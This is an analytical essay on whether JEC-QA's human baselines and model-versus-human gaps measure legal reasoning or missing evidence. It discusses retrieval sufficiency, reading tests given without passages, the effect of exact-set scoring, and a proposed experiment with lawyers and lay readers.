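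Real readers make mistakes even with every rule in front of them, so the true figures are probably higher. If lay readers got 85 per cent of the complete-evidence questions right, they would have needed about 47 per cent on the others. Even 30 per cent is well above the roughly 13 per cent expected from picking one option at random.

Readers can sometimes answer a question even when the evidence is incomplete. The missing paragraph may concern an option that they can rule out anyway, or the remaining paragraphs may hint at the rule. Readers can also use common sense to guess what the law says. Skilled readers can remember the missing rule, which would help explain how they got at least three-quarters of the incomplete case questions right.

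Zhong and colleagues don't say whether people answered the same questions used in the search check, or even a random sample of the benchmark. If the search worked better on the questions people answered, the minimums would fall. The minimum for lay readers would reach zero if 64 per cent of their questions had complete evidence, while the minimum for lawyers would reach zero at 81 per cent. The conclusion that many questions were answered without all the rules is therefore safer for lawyers than for lay readers.

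### What readers bring to the same text

Prior knowledge also affects how much people learn from the paragraphs the search finds. In 1988, Recht and Leslie had children in the seventh and eighth grades (roughly 12 to 14 years old) read a passage about baseball. The children then re-enacted the action, retold and summarised the story, and sorted sentences by importance. Those who knew more about baseball did better on every measure. As *Some context on context* (2020) explains, this was true of both good and poor readers.

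In *Background Knowledge and Comprehension*, slightly above-average readers in second grade read a passage about spiders. Those who already knew a lot about spiders did significantly better on questions that required an inference, but not on questions whose answers were in the text.

If adults read law in a similar way, legal training should help little when an option repeats a sentence from the passages and a great deal when the reader has to connect several rules. JEC-QA's human scores fit this prediction. People with legal training outscored those without it by about 6 points on knowledge questions and 27 on case questions. But the search also worked worse on case questions, so prior knowledge may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

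Lawyers also read differently. In a 1987 study, Mary Lundeberg asked ten legal experts and ten good readers without legal training to think aloud as they read a judge's opinion. Eight of the experts were law professors and two were attorneys. Oates (1997), in *Beating the Odds*, reproduces the results:

| Number of readers who did this, out of ten | Untrained readers | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|
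| Underlined the text | 5 | 6 |
| Reread the facts analytically | 5 | 9 |
| Reread the rule of the case analytically | 3 | 9 |
| Made up hypothetical cases | 0 | 4 |
| Agreed or disagreed with the court | 1 | 10 |

Lundeberg counted reading habits rather than right answers, and a judge's opinion differs from a page of search results. But returning to the rule would clearly help on a question like Bob's theft, where the answer depends on the exact day a person turns 16.

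Reading habits also vary among people with legal training. Oates describes Dorothy Deegan's study of 20 first-year law students who read the same law review article. Students from the top quarter of the class spent 59 per cent of their time posing and solving problems about the text, compared with 40 per cent for students from the bottom quarter.

Lawyers and lay readers both have trouble with legal wording. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson gave 105 US attorneys contract excerpts in traditional legal language and in plain English. According to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, the attorneys did better than lay people overall but still found the traditional version harder. A benchmark that supplies statutes word for word therefore tests how well people can read legal prose as well as how well they reason. Plain-language passages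 with the same rules would probably raise both human baselines.

People and models can also differ in how much of the evidence they use. JEC-QA's programs process all the retrieved paragraphs, up to 72 per question, whereas a person can stop after ten. But people can compare two paragraphs and see how one limits the other. Several of the 2019 models, including Co-matching, processed each paragraph separately, so they were poorly suited to connecting a rule in one paragraph with an exception in another.

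The models had the advantage of practice, with about 21,000 JEC-QA questions and answers to train on. Zhong and colleagues mention no practice for the lay readers. Some of the lawyers had presumably spent months on similar questions while preparing for the exam, though perhaps many years earlier.

Newer models tested in a "no passage" condition may already have seen the questions and their answers in training. Zheng and colleagues note that the past bar exam questions in their benchmark also appear in a public collection of training material. They keep the questions from the preparation book private and report separate results for them.

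### Judging whether a text is enough

Checking by hand whether passages contain every necessary rule is slow, which is presumably why JEC-QA did it for only a few hundred questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automated a similar judgement for general-knowledge questions. Under its definition, a text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

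A person or program can judge whether a text is sufficient to answer a question without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 test examples. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three existing data sets. One set contains questions that require several steps, and 55 per cent of them came with insufficient text.

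Leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly when the text they were given was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so the models could guess. In other cases, the text supplied one fact and the model recalled another, or the text made an ambiguous question clearer. The researchers think the main explanation is that many of the answers are already stored in the models. Models also made mistakes when the text was sufficient, sometimes because they failed to combine the facts.

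These percentages are close to the minimums for JEC-QA's human readers. The questions are too different for a direct comparison, but both people and models evidently often get answers right without complete evidence. So even when people and models are given the same evidence, their scores always include some answers that did not come from it.

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic checker to test whether legal evidence supported models' reasoning on bar exam questions from the same benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly without retrieval, but the evidence clearly supported its reasoning in only 62 per cent of those correct answers. The researchers also trained a smaller Llama model with rewards for sticking to the evidence. Its accuracy rose from 57 to 61 per cent, while the share of its correct answers with clear support rose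 from 33 to 68 per cent. The checker is only approximate, but its results suggest that two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well the evidence supports their reasoning.

To use the sufficiency test, a legal benchmark would have to count a text as sufficient only if it included every applicable rule and exception, and lawyers would have to check a sample of the labels. In JEC-QA's smuggling question, for example, the first two paragraphs support a plausible but wrong answer, that Alice and Bob committed both crimes, so a program could easily label them sufficient. Only someone who knows that the court should convict for just the more serious crime can tell that a rule is missing.

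With reliable labels, researchers could report each group's accuracy separately for complete and incomplete evidence, replacing the minimums calculated above with measurements. They could also have lawyers, lay people and models answer some comparable questions closed-book, without any passages. The improvement from closed-book to same-evidence scores would show how much each group gained from the text. JEC-QA has no closed-book scores for its human readers, so its results don't show how many of the lawyers' correct answers they could have given without the passages.

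## Does the gap between lay readers and a model measure reasoning?

JEC-QA's lay readers outscored its best model by 35.58 points. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the gap "mainly comes from the insufficiency of model reasoning ability." Their argument has three steps:

1. The lay readers had the same paragraphs as the models.
2. The lay readers had no advanced knowledge of law.
3. They still scored far higher, so the models' shortfall must lie mainly in reasoning.

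Reasoning here means combining the facts in a question with the rules in the passages to reach an answer that neither gives alone. The lay readers could have outscored the 2019 models by a large margin because of their general knowledge, their command of ordinary language or possibly their knowledge of the question format. Ruling out the text and legal training as sources of their advantage would therefore not show that reasoning produced it.

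The lay readers seem to have given only about 95 answers, but a 35-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The cause of the difference is much less certain.

### How much better retrieval could have changed

Zhong and colleagues checked whether poor search results could be to blame. They scored Co-matching, their strongest model on questions with one right answer, using the sample of questions whose search results they had examined by hand.

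| Co-matching's accuracy (%) | Knowledge questions | Case questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found all relevant paragraphs | 22.34 | 24.47 | 31.71 |
| Search missed some | 29.73 | 24.00 | 26.76 |
| Search found none | 21.05 | 16.36 | 29.79 |
| Question needs word matching | 20.20 | 28.00 | 31.91 |
| Question needs several logical steps | 25.00 | 18.62 | 30.30 |

Having all the relevant paragraphs instead of none raised the score by only 1.92 points overall. If Co-matching had done as well on every question as it did on those with complete evidence, its overall score would have risen from about 29.6 to 31.7 per cent. The same calculation gives a rise of about two points for case questions and a fall of about two for knowledge questions.

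With a sample of this size, the 1.92-point difference has a margin of error of more than ten points. The last column also contains a mistake or an unexplained change of method, because 22.34 and 24.47 cannot average 31.71. But even with a generous allowance for error, Co-matching scored below 40 per cent when it had every relevant paragraph, so missing paragraphs cannot explain most of the gap between its score and the lay readers' 64 per cent.

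Co-matching's accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 30.1 to 40.7 per cent as the search supplied more paragraphs, then levelled off. Zhong and colleagues took the plateau as proof that the models were limited by their reasoning ability rather than by the quality of the search results.

The plateau rules out the possibility that the search stopped just before it reached the useful paragraphs, but it doesn't show that the search ranked the right paragraphs highly. Even with 24 paragraphs per source, each option came with only 72 of the library's 79,433 paragraphs, and a rule that shares few words with the question could rank far below those. The test also left out case questions, where the search did worse. The ten-point rise is evidence that Co-matching got something from the text, which fits poorly with the researchers' remark that the models "cannot understand the reading materials at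 all."

### The model failed simple questions too

Co-matching's overall accuracy was low both on questions that require only spotting a matching sentence (31.91 per cent) and on questions that need several logical steps (30.30 per cent). This suggests that weak reasoning was not its main problem. Case questions fit the reasoning explanation better, with 28.00 per cent on word-matching questions against 18.62 on multi-step ones, but on knowledge questions accuracy was higher on the multi-step ones.

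A model that cannot reliably recognise a paraphrase will also fail at a four-step argument, and its score won't show which ability it lacked. Zhong and colleagues explain another of their results in a similar way. On questions with one right answer, six of the seven models did better on case questions than on knowledge questions, although case questions need several logical steps far more often. The researchers suggest that case questions involve simpler concepts, such as robbery, theft and murder, and that the models were poor at understanding concepts. If they are right, the models' weakness lies in knowing what words mean as much as in reasoning.

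General knowledge is hard to separate from reasoning in these models. Most of them started from word vectors, lists of numbers that the researchers had derived from a large collection of legal texts. These vectors capture which words occur in similar contexts, but a person also knows that nobody owns a star and that a killer cannot be innocent of every crime. BERT had been pretrained on a large body of Chinese text and still scored 22.51 per cent, below Co-matching's 26.06. So the kind of broad pretraining available in 2019 did not close the gap, at least in a system where BERT processed each paragraph separately.

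### What lay readers could do without the law

The lay readers probably gave correct answers to at least about a third of the questions with incomplete evidence, so they must have used more than the rules they were given. They may have relied on everyday knowledge or ruled out implausible options.

Elimination alone has a limited effect. Even in the question about Bob, where one option contradicts the other three, elimination raises the chance of a correct guess to only 12.5 per cent, far below the lay readers' average.

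Everyday knowledge could help more, though it can also mislead. Anyone would guess that stabbing a witness in the heart is homicide. They would also guess that taking a laptop is theft, which is wrong here because Bob is still 15. To get credit for the question, a lay reader had to find and apply the rule about age.

A study of law graduates gives some reason to doubt that test-taking tricks and common sense help much on bar exam questions. In *A Think-Aloud Approach to Understanding Performance on the Multistate Bar Examination*, Bonner recorded 25 graduates as they talked through nine US bar exam questions, and had them answer 39 more silently. Those who spent more of their talk applying legal principles scored higher. Those who made more use of test-taking strategies, such as elimination and looking for clues, did not score significantly higher or lower. In some analyses, graduates who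 relied more on inferences from outside the facts and the law did significantly worse.

Bonner's participants had studied law, however. Those who fell back on common sense may have done so because they had forgotten the rule, so their lower scores may reflect forgetting rather than common sense. Lay readers had only common sense to fall back on. Testing them without the passages would show directly how well they could do without the law.

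### Reading tests without the passage

Researchers had tried this on people long before JEC-QA. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the US university admission test without the passages. The students scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. The researchers concluded that the test substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

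Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able secondary school students how they answered the questions without the passages. The students most often mentioned choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions and working out the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies were also the most likely to succeed. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 students scored above chance but below 10,000 others who had the passages, by as much as 21 points on some questions.

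Freedle and Kostin thought that Katz's group had exaggerated the problem. *The SAT Reading Task in Question* recounts that they related the difficulty of reading questions to 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features explained little. Both sides could be right, because passages can affect how hard a question is even if many students can answer it without them.

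Working out the theme of a missing text is a kind of reasoning, too. *BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone who sees only these might pick the can merely because it is the only drink, or because they infer that the question is about recycling. So people's scores without the passages may partly reflect good reasoning.

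Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran a version of this test on models by replacing either the passage or the question with unrelated material. In a set of children's stories where the model has to supply a missing verb, one model scored 55.7 per cent without the story and 52.5 per cent with it. On SQuAD, another model's share of exact answers fell from 70.7 per cent to 0.6 per cent without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton advised researchers to publish such results with every reading data set. Zhong and colleagues, writing the following year, reported no such results for JEC-QA. Even their smallest setting, one paragraph per source, gave the model three paragraphs per option.

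Legal exams can have the same weakness. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models only the four answer options from exam questions for future Ukrainian appeal judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, chose correctly 38.3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could guess, and the stronger GPT-5.6 still got 51.5 per cent of the rest right. Most of the weaker models gained almost nothing from the options after Ovcharov corrected for their tendency to favour certain answer positions.

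On LEXam, the two models that had gained most from the Ukrainian options did no better than chance, because every option in the part Ovcharov tested only refers to numbered statements, as in "i and iii". JEC-QA's published options have content of their own, like those in the Ukrainian exam. Ovcharov did not test people, so it is unknown whether a lay reader, or even a lawyer, could do what GPT-5.6 did.

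### When people and a model both lose the passage

One study, *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020), tested people and a model on the same questions, with and without the passage. The questions came from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese pupils, and OneStopQA, the researchers' own set of questions on newspaper articles. The people were online workers who received a bonus for each right answer, and each question was shown to them either with or without its passage. The model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained separately for each condition.

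| Accuracy (%) | Without passage | With passage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, people | 39.3 | 74.8 | 35.5 |
| RACE, RoBERTa | 47.1 | 82.9 | 35.8 |
| OneStopQA, people | 31.9 | 80.7 | 48.8 |
| OneStopQA, RoBERTa | 37.2 | 86.0 | 48.8 |

RoBERTa beat the online workers by 8.1 points on RACE and 5.3 on OneStopQA with the passages, and by almost exactly as much without them. People and model gained about the same amount from reading, so RoBERTa's lead doesn't show that it is the better reader.

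A gap between lay readers and a model can be split in this way whenever both have taken the test twice. Let *L* and *M* be the accuracy of the lay readers and the model with passages, and *L₀* and *M₀* their accuracy without. Then

L − M = (L₀ − M₀) + [(L − L₀) − (M − M₀)].

The first term of the sum is the gap between lay readers and the model before either reads the passages. The term in square brackets is the difference in how much each gains from reading them. Only the bracketed term could be evidence about how well people and models use the passages.

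For JEC-QA, *L* is 64.21 and *M* is 28.63, but *L₀* and *M₀* are unknown. Suppose the model would have scored 13 per cent without the passages, about what a program gets by picking one option at random. If the lay readers would have scored 40 per cent without them, then 27 of the 36 points in the gap do not come from reading the passages. If they would have scored 15 per cent, nearly the whole gap comes from the model's poorer use of the passages. Zhong and colleagues' results are compatible with both cases.

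The split is only a rough guide. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that a model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily use the same shortcut when it has the question. People may likewise abandon a good guess after reading. People and models can also get equal scores by very different methods. In Berzak and colleagues' study, people and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18 per cent of the RACE questions, about the overlap expected if their guesses were unrelated.

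### How the scoring stretches the gap

Part of the gap comes from exact-set scoring. If readers judge the four options independently, a reader who is right on 90 per cent of options gets 66 per cent of questions right, while one who is right on 73 per cent of options gets only 28 per cent. These scores are close to those of the lay readers and the best model, so a difference of 17 points per option can become about 37 points per question.

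Real judgements are not independent, and many JEC-QA questions have only one right answer, so 90 and 73 per cent are illustrations rather than estimates. The lay readers' lead is still real. In the example, the weaker reader misjudges 27 options in a hundred and the stronger one 10, which is a large difference in skill. But the 36-point gap would look smaller under a rule that gave credit for each option.

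Lay readers' lead over Co-matching shows the effect in JEC-QA itself:

| Lay readers' lead over Co-matching (points) | Knowledge questions | Case questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one right answer | 37.30 | 13.59 | 23.53 |
| Full mix of questions | 45.74 | 29.39 | 38.15 |

Adding questions with several right answers widened the model's overall lead by nearly 15 points. The format may explain some of that increase, since the lay readers may have known which questions had a single answer, while the model did not.

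Knowing how many answers are right can raise a model's score considerably. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from six fields, including law, that each had several right answers. OpenAI's o3 did best, yet it found the exact set only 41.8 per cent of the time, even though 87.5 per cent of the options it ticked were right. Telling three other models how many options to tick raised their average exact-set score from 33 to 54 per cent.

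Some questions on Japan's bar exam require several true-or-false judgements, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reports that a model built for Japanese law earned 33 per cent of the points on these questions and 86 per cent on questions that require choosing the correct pair of statements.

The lay readers' lead over Co-matching is much narrower on case questions, which more often need several logical steps. If the gap mainly measured reasoning, it should be wider there. The lay readers did worse on case questions than on other questions, unlike the lawyers and most of the models. This pattern is tentative because it depends on few human answers. For instance, the 13.59-point lead on case questions with one right answer is consistent with the lay readers getting just 15 out of 24 right.

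### The missing control

The first argument in JEC-QA supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. The 2019 models made much poorer use of a question and its search results than people without legal experience did, and poor retrieval explains little of the gap. It is still unclear whether the models lacked reasoning, general knowledge or a basic grasp of the wording, and the fact that newer models match the lay readers' score doesn't settle this.

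The comparison lacks a control in which lay readers answer the same questions without the paragraphs, alongside models trained and tested without them. Berzak and colleagues used different people for the two conditions, so nobody saw a question twice, but this design needs enough participants to even out differences between the groups. In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, the same human experts answered under both conditions. They answered each question, explained their reasoning and stated their confidence, then answered again with background material. This compares each person with themselves, though some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

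A third condition, with the correct legal text supplied, would help to separate reasoning from retrieval. Shin tested a language model under all three conditions. On true-or-false statements about Japan's Civil Code, it scored 64.8 per cent without any text, 79.5 with retrieved articles and 80.6 with the correct ones. The correct articles raised the score only slightly above retrieval, and the model still misjudged about one statement in five, so Shin attributes the remaining errors to reasoning. On four-option questions about more specialised statutes, the three scores were 58.0, 77.0 and 93.6 per cent, so supplying the correct articles eliminated most of the errors that remained after retrieval.

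## Does the gap between lawyers and lay readers measure missing evidence?

Zhong and colleagues blamed weak reasoning for the models' low scores, but concluded that the gap between lawyers and lay readers "mainly comes from the quality of retrieval." Lawyers outscored lay readers by 6.35 points on knowledge questions and by 26.72 points on case questions, where the search program had missed relevant paragraphs more often.

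Both groups read the same paragraphs, but lawyers may have scored higher because they could often recall a rule the search had missed, while lay readers had to guess. If this explains nearly all of the gap, a search that found every needed rule would bring lay readers close to the lawyers' level.

Lawyers may also be better at applying a rule once they have it in front of them. They are practised at checking whether the facts meet each condition of a rule, looking for exceptions, and deciding which of two rules takes priority. Case questions probably need these skills more, since 66 per cent of them involve several logical steps, compared with 8 per cent of knowledge questions. If these skills explain the gap, lay readers would still score far below lawyers even if their search found everything relevant.

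Part of the lead may have nothing to do with either, since some of the lawyers may have seen the questions before.

The scoring rule doesn't explain the pattern. On questions with a single right answer, where exact-set scoring makes no difference, lawyers led lay readers by 3.72 points on knowledge questions and 24.34 on case questions.

### One gap and two unknowns

The two explanations make different predictions about questions with complete evidence. As before, let *c* be the share of those questions. Let *d₁* be the lawyers' lead on them, and *d₂* their lead on the rest. The expertise gap *G* is then

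G = c·d₁ + (1 − c)·d₂.

For case questions, *G* is 26.72 points and *c* is 0.39. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values fit:

| Lawyers' lead with complete evidence (points) | Lawyers' lead with incomplete evidence (points) | Part of the gap due to missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | All |
| 13 | 35 | Half |
| 27 | 27 | None |

The last column is based on the assumption that the two sets of questions are otherwise alike. In that case, *d₁* is the lead that lawyers would keep if the search found every rule, and missing evidence accounts for the rest of the gap, *G* − *d₁*. The gap comes "mainly" from retrieval only if lawyers lead by less than about 13 points on case questions with complete evidence.

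Zhong and colleagues did not report that lead. Breaking down the human scores by search result, as they did for Co-matching, would have provided both unknowns directly.

For the top row of the table, suppose that lay readers did as well as lawyers whenever the evidence was complete, and that lawyers did at least as well with complete evidence as without it. The lay readers must then have answered at least 85 per cent of the complete-evidence case questions correctly, and no more than 41 per cent of the others. This is possible, but it would mean that people with no legal experience, once given the rules, apply several of them to a set of facts as well as lawyers do.

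The opposite extreme, that lawyers led only when the evidence was complete, is much harder to believe. Lay readers would then have scored at most 31 per cent with all the rules and at least 75 per cent without them.

### Why is the case gap so much larger?

Comparing knowledge questions with case questions gives a rough test of the retrieval explanation. If missing evidence were the only cause of the gap, and lawyers had the same average lead on all questions with incomplete evidence, the gap for each type would be proportional to its share of such questions. That share is about 40 per cent for knowledge questions and 61 per cent for case questions, so the case gap should be about 1.5 times the knowledge gap, but in JEC-QA it is 4.2 times as large.

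Failures were only 1.75 times as common on case questions as on knowledge questions, even if we count only complete failures. Giving partial failures some weight as well lowers the ratio.

The retrieval explanation can still fit if a missing rule hurts lay readers more on case questions than on knowledge questions. The lawyers' lead per incomplete question would have to be about 16 points on knowledge questions and 44 on case questions. Such a difference is plausible because a lay reader who lacks the definition of a legal term can often guess from its ordinary meaning. But in the smuggling question, a reader who never sees the paragraphs on concurrence will probably tick two crimes and get no credit.

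But this version of the explanation depends on how many steps a question needs, as well as on what the search missed. The same figures also fit an explanation in which the search matters much less. Suppose lawyers gain *a* points when the evidence is incomplete and *b* points when the question needs several logical steps, with both gains applying when both conditions hold. Then

0.40a + 0.08b = 6.35 (knowledge questions)

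0.61a + 0.66b = 26.72 (case questions).

With unrounded shares, *a* is about 9 and *b* about 32. In this solution, missing evidence accounts for fewer than 6 of the 27 points on case questions, so the published scores cannot establish that the gap comes "mainly" from missing evidence. The solution is also not evidence that reasoning causes most of the gap, because two gaps and two unknowns nearly always produce some solution.

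The ratio of 4.2 is very uncertain because the human scores come from so few answers. The mismatch is evidence against the simplest form of the retrieval explanation but doesn't refute it.

### What a reader needs to judge Bob

The question about Bob, who steals and kills on his sixteenth birthday, shows that it can be hard to separate the effect of missing rules from that of skill. Zhong and colleagues print two paragraphs with the question. One exempts 14- and 15-year-olds from robbery and theft, and the other explains how to count age.

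These let a lay reader narrow the answer to two options, intentional homicide and no crime at all. To do so, the reader has to take the paragraph on age, whose only example is a fourteenth birthday, and apply it to the sixteenth to see that Bob is still 15.

Neither paragraph states that a 15-year-old can be guilty of homicide. The reader could infer this from the paragraph on under-16s, which mentions only robbery and theft, or assume that a 15-year-old who kills a witness is criminally liable. Most people would probably guess correctly, but the two paragraphs are still not strictly complete evidence, because they omit a rule needed for the answer.

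Lawyers know that rule and know to check whether it applies. *未成年人法律援助辩护律师培训手册* (冯, 孙 and colleagues, 2021), a training manual for lawyers who defend minors, advises them to establish whether a young suspect has turned 12, 14, 16 or 18, and to ask for proof of birth. A lawyer with this habit would check Bob's age before thinking about the crimes. A lay reader might not notice the dates until the paragraph on age drew attention to them.

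The missing rule is in Article 17 of China's Criminal Law. In China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), an English text that predates the latest change to the article, people are generally responsible for their crimes from age 16. Those aged 14 or 15 are responsible only for certain crimes, including intentional homicide, rape, arson and robbery, but not theft.

The paragraph is right about theft but, read literally, wrong about robbery, because a 15-year-old who robs someone at knifepoint is criminally responsible. Bob's case is less simple because it began as a theft. Under Article 269 of the Criminal Law, a thief who uses violence on the spot to avoid arrest is treated as a robber. A lawyer who remembered only Articles 17 and 269 could reasonably conclude that Bob committed robbery.

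Under Article 10 of the Supreme People's Court's interpretation on juvenile criminal cases, adopted in December 2005, a person aged 14 or 15 who steals and then intentionally kills someone to resist arrest is convicted of intentional homicide. Article 2 counts age from the day after the birthday. The answer key is therefore correct, and the paragraph gives the right result for Bob even though it misstates the general rule. Zhong and colleagues translated their examples from Chinese for illustration, so the translation may have omitted a qualification.

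This makes the question an odd test of expertise. A lay reader who trusts the paragraph gets the right answer, as does a lawyer who remembers all the relevant law, but a lawyer who remembers only part of it may wrongly choose robbery.

Legal scholars still disagree on this point. Chen (2023) argues in *Comments on Article 17 of the Criminal Law* that people aged 14 or 15 should be liable for robbery in three situations where the law treats other conduct as robbery, and in one where two provisions overlap.

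A similar dispute arose over younger children. Since 2021, children aged 12 or 13 can be liable for intentional killings and some extremely serious injuries if the country's highest prosecutors approve. The law refers to "the crime of" intentional homicide, and *低龄非免责金牌 暴力须依法追责* (时, 2026) reports that officials disagreed about a child who kills someone during a robbery or kidnapping. Some looked at the final charge, which might not be homicide, while others looked at the act. New rules base liability on the act. China Daily's *Rules regulate juveniles' liability* (2026) confirms that 16 remains the general age of responsibility, so the change would not affect Bob.

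A lay reader has no reason to suspect that the name of the charge could matter. Adding the relevant provision to the passages might not help, since officials disagreed about its wording.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out how much of the gap comes from missing evidence, researchers would have to vary the evidence. Lawyers and lay readers would answer the same case questions with no passages, with the retrieved passages, and with complete passages. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the gap, using JEC-QA's scores for the retrieved-passages condition.

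| Condition | If missing rules cause the gap | If skill in applying rules causes it |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | Lawyers stay near 85 per cent, and lay readers fall below 58 | Both groups fall, because lawyers also relied on the passages |
| Retrieved passages | Lawyers score 85 per cent and lay readers 58 | The same |
| Complete passages | Lay readers rise to about 85 per cent, and lawyers barely change | Both groups improve by similar amounts, and the gap stays near 27 points |

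The change from retrieved to complete passages matters most. If it reduced the gap from 27 points to 18, for example, missing evidence would account for about a third of the original gap. The condition without passages measures how much each group already knows or can guess. If lawyers scored 80 per cent without passages, their high score in JEC-QA would come mostly from memory.

Each person should see each question only once, and the researchers should assign the conditions at random. This experiment compares the same question with and without the missing rules. Sorting JEC-QA's existing questions by whether the search succeeded would be a weaker test, because questions with complete evidence may be easier for other reasons.

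A researcher could complete the passages by replacing some irrelevant paragraphs with the missing rules while keeping the total length the same. This would be better than giving readers only the three or four paragraphs they need, because lay readers might then improve just from not having to find those paragraphs among up to 72. A further group could receive only the necessary paragraphs, which would show how much difficulty the search causes.

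The added text should state the rule without applying it to the facts. Otherwise, it could give away the answer, as the explanation about the private school did in the US bar exam benchmark. Lawyers should prepare the text, and other lawyers should check that nothing is missing.

High scores make the results harder to interpret. Lawyers score 85 per cent on case questions, so they can gain at most 15 points, while lay readers can gain 42. Suppose complete passages triple both groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Lay readers would rise from 58 to 81 per cent and lawyers from 85 to 94, so the gap would fall from 27 points to 14. Missing evidence would then seem to have caused about half the gap, even though the passages improved both groups' odds equally. Harder questions, on which lawyers score perhaps 60 or 70 per cent, would reduce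 this problem. Researchers should also report the change in odds.

Finally, the questions should be new. A lawyer who has already practised a question may remember the answer without remembering or applying the rule, and would then score well under all three conditions.

### Partial versions of the experiment

The legal benchmarks from Switzerland, Greece and Taiwan did not test lay readers, and JEC-QA tested both groups under only one condition. Researchers have run parts of the experiment in other fields, mostly in medicine.

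Some tests change the evidence but have only one group of readers. For *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), three people answered 30 questions about US Treasury bulletins, first by searching the whole collection and then with the exact pages they needed. Their average accuracy rose from 34.6 to 51.1 per cent. Having the right pages helped, though some of the improvement may have come from trying the same questions again. Even with those pages, people got about half the answers wrong, so questions can still be hard when readers have all the evidence.

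*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tested only skilled readers. Its questions come from the titles of medical research articles, such as whether taking statins before heart surgery reduces irregular heartbeats afterwards, and are answered yes, no or maybe. One medical degree candidate read each article's abstract without its conclusion and answered 78.0 per cent of the questions correctly, while another, who saw the conclusion, scored 90.4 per cent.

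The 12.4-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the extra text, because a different person worked under each condition. The conclusion also tends to state the answer, so it resembles an answer-key explanation more than a missing rule. The two candidates also produced the answer key themselves. They kept the answers that matched and discussed each remaining question until they agreed or dropped it, so both scores are probably higher than an independent key would have given.

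*BIOMRC* (Stavropoulos, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the comparison in JEC-QA. Two biomedical experts and three graduate students in computer science read the same abstracts. Each question was the article's title with one medical term removed, and the readers chose the missing term from those in the abstract, which always included the right answer. The experts scored 85.00 per cent and the students 81.67, a gap of just over three points.

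This small gap fits the idea that lay readers do nearly as well as specialists when they have the necessary text. But filling in a blank in a title is much simpler than deciding a criminal case, and 30 questions are very few. The students also made mistakes with the answer in front of them. One title was about the condition of the heart and blood vessels in patients with an unnamed illness. Both experts chose respiratory mycoplasmosis, the lung infection that the study was about. Two of the three students chose damage or infection of the heart muscle, which fits the title but not the study.

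In another set of 30 questions, the researchers replaced the medical terms with codes so that nobody could use prior knowledge of a disease or drug. The experts' lead grew to about six points (61.67 per cent against the students' 55.56), though it should have vanished if it came only from such knowledge. Stavropoulos and colleagues suggest that experts are better at using the surrounding text to work out what a coded term might be.

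The experts' lead over the students may also partly reflect a greater willingness to guess. Readers could skip questions, but a skipped question counted as wrong. The students skipped 13.33 per cent of the coded questions and the experts 1.67 per cent. On the questions they answered, the students were right about 64 per cent of the time and the experts about 63 per cent. This doesn't show that the two groups read equally well, because the students may have skipped the hardest questions. It is not known whether JEC-QA's lay readers could leave questions blank.

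*CliCR* (Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) compared two readers with linguistics backgrounds, one who also had a background in medicine and one who knew little about it. Both answered the same questions about reports of individual patients. The medical reader led by up to seven points on F1, a score that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The lead was ten points on questions that required connecting facts the text did not explicitly connect. With only one reader of each kind, the result could easily reflect the individuals, but its direction matches JEC-QA, where the expertise gap is also larger on questions that need several steps.

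It is debatable whether those ten points reflect skill or missing evidence. A doctor who connects a symptom in a medical report with a disease may be reasoning better than a lay reader, or may know a fact that the report omits because its intended readers know it. Legal texts also omit such facts. A statute that lists the crimes for which a 15-year-old is responsible doesn't need to add that the list is exhaustive, since lawyers will read it that way. Before running the full experiment, researchers would have to decide whether "complete" passages should include this background. The more of it they include, the more of the lawyers' advantage they will attribute to missing evidence.

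## How much error a human baseline carries

JEC-QA's human scores seem to come from about 95 answers by lay readers and 143 by skilled readers. Those counts are enough to estimate the sampling error, which is how far a score might be from the true average just because of which people and questions were in the test.

### Working back from the decimals

In 2017, Nick Brown and James Heathers published the GRIM test, a simple check on reported averages. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05, and a published average of 3.47 must be a mistake. Brown and Heathers applied the test to psychology articles, and about half of the 71 they could check contained at least one impossible average.

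The JEC-QA counts come from the same arithmetic in reverse, because Zhong and colleagues report the percentages and leave out the sample sizes.

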